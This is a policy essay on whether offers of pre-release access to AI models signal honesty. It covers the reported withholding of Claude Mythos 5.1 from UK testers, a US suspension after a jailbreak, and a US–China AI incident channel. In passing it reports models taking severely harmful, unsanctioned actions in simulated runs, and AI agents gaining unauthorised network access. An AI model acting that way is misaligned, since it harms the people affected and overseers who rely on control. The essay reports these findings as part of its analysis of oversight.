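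An offer of access reveals something about intent only if a party with something to hide would be less likely to make it. Russia accepted a Swiss inspection near the Ukrainian border in 2021 and invaded Ukraine the following February. Whether or not Moscow had already decided to invade, a state planning an attack could have accepted that inspection without revealing its plan, because inspectors can count soldiers without learning their orders.

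An offer of access is usually credible only if the party making it gives something up or takes a risk. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a government to make a signal credible. It can sink costs by spending up front, for example by sending troops abroad, or it can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it later if it backs down, such as making a public commitment. A developer that builds a secure room for evaluators has sunk a cost, but a rich company with something to hide could build one too. A contract that lets the evaluators publish whatever they find is more informative, because a company that expects bad findings has more to fear from signing it.

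Andrew Kydd applies similar reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A reassuring gesture has to be risky enough that a state planning to exploit the other side would not make it, but safe enough that a trustworthy state would. One of his cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

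The same two limits apply to a visit. Suppose that a developer gains 5 from being believed, loses 2 in exposed commercial secrets from any visit, and loses another 10 if it is caught concealing something. (These numbers, and those in the rest of this discussion of theory, are illustrative.) An honest developer gains 3 by accepting. If the visit has a 60% chance of exposing a concealer, the concealer loses 6 on average by accepting and should refuse. If the host chooses what the visitors see and the chance drops to 10%, the concealer gains 1.5 on average and accepts, so accepting a visit no longer distinguishes an honest developer from a concealer. But if the visit is so intrusive that the developer loses 6 in secrets, an honest developer refuses too.

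Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known account of how steps a state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. The problem is worst when others can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Government testing of AI models has this difficulty, because an agency that measures how well a model breaks into networks can use the result to warn hospitals and power companies, but also learns how useful the model would be in an attack. A foreign government that sees the NSA examining unreleased American models can't tell which use the agency has in mind, and may decide it needs a similar arrangement with its own developers.

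### What an offer or a refusal is worth

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into numbers. Let π be the government's estimate, before it asks for a visit, that the host is concealing something. Let a be the share of honest hosts that accept a visit and k the share of concealing hosts that do. After an acceptance, the estimate becomes

πk / (πk + (1 − π)a)

and after a refusal it becomes

π(1 − k) / (π(1 − k) + (1 − π)(1 − a))

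If visitors initially see a 20% chance that a host is concealing something, and 95% of honest hosts and 80% of concealing ones accept visits, then acceptance lowers that estimate only to 17%, while refusal raises it to 50%. Out of 1,000 hosts, 760 honest and 160 concealing ones would accept, and 40 of each would refuse.

A refusal is much weaker evidence of concealment when a third party is pressing hosts to refuse. If 40% of honest hosts and 50% of concealing ones turn visitors away under that pressure, a refusal raises the estimated probability that the host is concealing something only to 24%. Most of the refusals then come from honest hosts that would otherwise have agreed to the visit.

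| Illustrative situation | Honest hosts that accept | Concealing hosts that accept | Estimate after acceptance | Estimate after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 95% | 80% | 17% | 50% |
| Pressure to refuse | 60% | 50% | 17% | 24% |
| Pressure to accept | 99% | 95% | 19% | 56% |
| Very searching visit, no pressure | 90% | 20% | 5% | 67% |

Often the government doesn't know whether the host was pressured to refuse. If it thinks there was a 50% chance of pressure, and that honest and concealing hosts are equally likely to face it, a refusal takes its estimate that the host is concealing something to 28%. Even a 10% chance of pressure lowers that estimate to 40%, from 50% with no pressure. A government should therefore consider even an unconfirmed rumour that somebody told the host to refuse when it interprets the refusal.

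### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release and that comparable American organisations had received it. It also reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the story without verifying it independently.

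The British government did not deny a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing institute. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Anthropic gave no public reason for the reported decision.

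The evidence that Washington was responsible is weaker. Some Whitehall officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to the model in the US and abroad. That suggests Washington had some influence over who received the model, but not that it objected to the British testers in particular.

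Later in September, unnamed sources told Politico that the office of the US National Cyber Director wanted American testing to come first (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request, which makes it more believable that there was one. But the reported request concerned new models, and it isn't publicly established that it was already in force when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

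Commentators drew different conclusions. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety, because he thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

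Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid a tester that had recently embarrassed it by reporting Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. None of these commentators made that accusation, and there is some evidence against it. eWeek reported that Anthropic published its own finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. A company that mainly wanted to hide bad results would probably have withheld the 30% figure, although Anthropic did choose which test to publish.

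Another European body's experience is further evidence against a grudge. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not get Mythos 5.1 either. A rule about foreign access would explain both cases, but it would have to be new, because UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. eWeek asked what had changed, and no one has publicly answered.

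So the missing test should have made British officials only slightly more suspicious of Anthropic, but much more worried about depending on access that another government can interrupt. They were already worried about this in August, when, according to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Jervis observed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, so officials who expected to lose access may have been quick to see one missing model as the start of a trend.

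The Next Web sensibly suggested watching the next launches to find out. The early results pointed towards a trend, since by Kelly's count Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. But UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so American developers had not shut the institute out altogether. Whether the institute receives Anthropic's next restricted model will be better evidence about Anthropic.

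### The June suspension and the word "voluntary"

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. The ban extended to foreigners employed by American AI companies, according to Minval Politika, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users. The company complied but described the problem as only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", ITPro reported. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. According to ITPro, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to its models.

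The administration reportedly also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Throughout this period officials continued to describe participation in testing as voluntary.

Export controls and the testing arrangement rest on different legal powers, and a company can decline the tests without breaking any law. But the developer has seen the same government take a rival's product off the market and restore it after the rival offered more access. A later request will seem less voluntary to the developer, even if the official who makes it has nothing to do with export controls.

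One interpretation is that officials imposed the controls because of a real security flaw and lifted them when Anthropic fixed it. The improved safeguards and the fairly quick reversal support this. Another is that the controls gave the government leverage to obtain earlier access, and the terms of the settlement support that reading. Anthropic improved the safeguards and agreed to earlier access before the dispute ended, so the outcome can't show which concession mattered. It would help to know whether officials asked for early access at the start or the company volunteered it, and whether officials would have lifted the controls for the technical repairs alone.

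A third suspicion is that the government was singling out Anthropic after their dispute over military uses of Claude. The government reportedly asked OpenAI to limit a model too, which counts against this because it suggests that officials weren't only concerned about Anthropic. But the treatment was still unequal, since Anthropic's model was legally restricted. Comparing how serious the two models' weaknesses were would provide better evidence.

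According to Minval Politika, foreign governments complained that the ban in effect punished America's allies, and the European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Washington may have been thinking mainly about a faulty safeguard, but its allies noticed the nationality of the people who lost access.

The episode also makes cooperation harder to interpret. When companies expect trouble if they refuse, nearly all will accept, including those with something to hide. In the table's illustrative example of this, acceptance lowers the estimated probability that a company is hiding something only from 20% to 19%. A government that pressures developers may see more models, but it learns less about the developers from their agreement.

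Saying that access is voluntary also reveals little about a government's intentions, since it would say so whether or not it planned to punish refusals. It could make the assurance more credible by publishing the conditions under which it will restrict a model, and by leaving that decision to officials who don't receive early access. Breaking those rules would be visible and would expose the government to challenges in court or in Congress. The assurances in 2026 came with no comparable commitment.

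### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. He also said he hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state actors.

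Days later Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares their governments' accounts. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House described the results similarly, but it called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese ministry used "AI".

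The difference in names probably reflects Trump's taste more than a dispute over substance. But the two governments gave different impressions of whether they had agreed on two words, and they have not yet defined more important terms. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

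VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

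Chinese commentary raises many of the same issues. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents governments must report and how soon, and what happens when a government fails to report. It also wanted China to take a full part in AI discussions and more countries to have a say. Its position on incident reporting, at least, is close to what the American experts describe.

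Better definitions won't make assurances given over a hotline credible. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. If Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and Beijing calls, Washington will say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same. In Jervis's terms, this answer is purely a signal, and it should hardly change Beijing's estimate of whether the attack was deliberate.

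A warning that comes before the other side has noticed anything is much more convincing, because an attacker would expose its own operation by sending one. Suppose, again for illustration, that Beijing would otherwise consider an attack and an accident equally likely, and that the American government would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. An early warning would then reduce the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 8%. Washington could also send the developer's logs, preferably in a form that Chinese engineers could compare with the traces on their own systems.

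A government can give early warning only if it finds out in time. If the visa application that Anthropic took four months to notice had gone to a Chinese ministry, a warning call four months later might have looked like a confession made for fear of exposure, even though the company had not known. Triolo's point about reporting at home therefore matters for trust as well as administration.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would not give either side access to the other's models, but it could help each understand the other's results. Each side may still hold back its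 best method for measuring hacking ability, because such a method also helps a government decide which models would make good weapons.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, amid what The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes as new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. The next day Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in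 charge of military AI*).

The two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue, which was separate from the summit, for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri still treated the round as upcoming and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the round took place is unconfirmed.

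The firmest result so far is therefore the agreement both governments put in writing, to talk and to create a channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this may be close to the most the relationship can currently support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence. Either side could start to show that it intends to go further by reporting an embarrassing incident early and without being asked.

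### Four readings of the same access

At least two explanations of each of these episodes have supporters. The main interpretations of access predict different behaviour, so evidence can sometimes distinguish between them.

| Reading | Who holds it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on safety | The Cabinet Office, on its work with Anthropic; Bessent, on the dialogue with China | Findings lead to repairs; access continues after a bad report | Access shrinks as soon as findings become awkward |
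| Publicity | Mother Jones, on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | The host chooses what visitors see and controls what they publish | Visitors publish harsh findings without the host's approval |
| Intelligence-gathering | Russia's former defence minister, on military inspections; critics of the NSA's double role in testing models | Visitors ask for things they don't need; findings reach agencies with other uses for them | Narrow questions and enforced limits on sharing |
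| A step towards licensing | Adam Thierer, on the American testing framework | Companies that refuse suffer for it; releases wait for official approval | A company refuses and releases its model without trouble |

OpenAI kept giving UK AISI models after unflattering reports, so the record of their work together fits cooperation best. Good publicity was probably a motive too, but a company interested only in publicity would have looked for a more obliging tester. Of the events of 2026, the June suspension best fits the licensing reading, although a single case can't show that there was a plan.

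The evidence about intelligence-gathering is the weakest, because outsiders can't see where findings go. When Russian visitors toured American drug company sites in 1994, their hosts couldn't tell whether the visitors were checking for weapons or looking for something to use in an argument. Similarly, a developer that gives the NSA an unreleased model couldn't tell from the agency's silence whether it had a second use for the model.

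People also disagree about what access should become. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, complained that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Thierer sees signs of a similar outcome in Washington and objects to it. The two could agree about what the government is doing and still judge its intentions differently.

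Looking for a single intention may also be a mistake. Jervis found that observers tend to think the other side is more centralised and more deliberate than it is. The US government in 2026 included a commerce department that ran voluntary tests, a defence department in court with one of the developers, and a White House office that reportedly wanted to go first, ahead of the British. Foreign officials could easily mistake a change of course by one of them for a shift in national policy. Asking which office made a decision, and whether it bound the others, will often be more useful than asking what the US government as a whole intends.

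### Terms that leave less to guess

The two sides can avoid some of this guesswork by writing down a visit's purpose beforehand, such as finding out whether a model's filters stop requests for help with biological weapons. The visitor then has to justify asking for anything unrelated, and the host can object without seeming to hide something. The EU's AI Act already requires the Commission to state a purpose when it demands information from a developer. A stated purpose can be false, but a visitor who claims to be testing biology filters and keeps asking about the training budget soon reveals another aim.

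Limits on the use of findings address the fear of spying more directly. An agreement could specify which agencies may see a result, bar its use in contract negotiations, and prevent intelligence agencies from using an unpatched weakness that testers discovered. The last limit would be hard for a government to accept and even harder for a company to check. Still, an official who objects to misuse can cite a written ban, and a leak does more damage to a government that has broken one. The agreement should include an exception for urgent danger and specify who can invoke it.

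The parties can also agree that a refusal must come with a reason, chosen from a short list such as security, lack of staff, legal advice or a government's instruction. A host with something to conceal would lie about its reason, so the most useful reasons are those that somebody else can confirm. In the illustrative example, a British official who thought it equally likely that the US government had or hadn't applied pressure would put the chance of concealment at 28% after a refusal. Confirmation from the US government would lower this to 24%, while a credible denial would raise it to 50%. An honest company therefore has reason to want its government to admit that it asked for the refusal, but the government may prefer to keep its ally uncertain.

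Finally, the visitors should record what they did not see, including model versions they requested but never received, missing logs, staff they couldn't interview and tests they had no time to finish, along with the host's explanation for each. METR and Redwood's investigators did some of this after the Hugging Face attack, when they disclosed how much was missing from their transcripts. Records from several visits would also show whether the same gaps recur. A host that withholds a different item each time, for different reasons, may just be disorganised, but if the same data centre is unavailable on every visit, the next inspectors would know to ask for it first.
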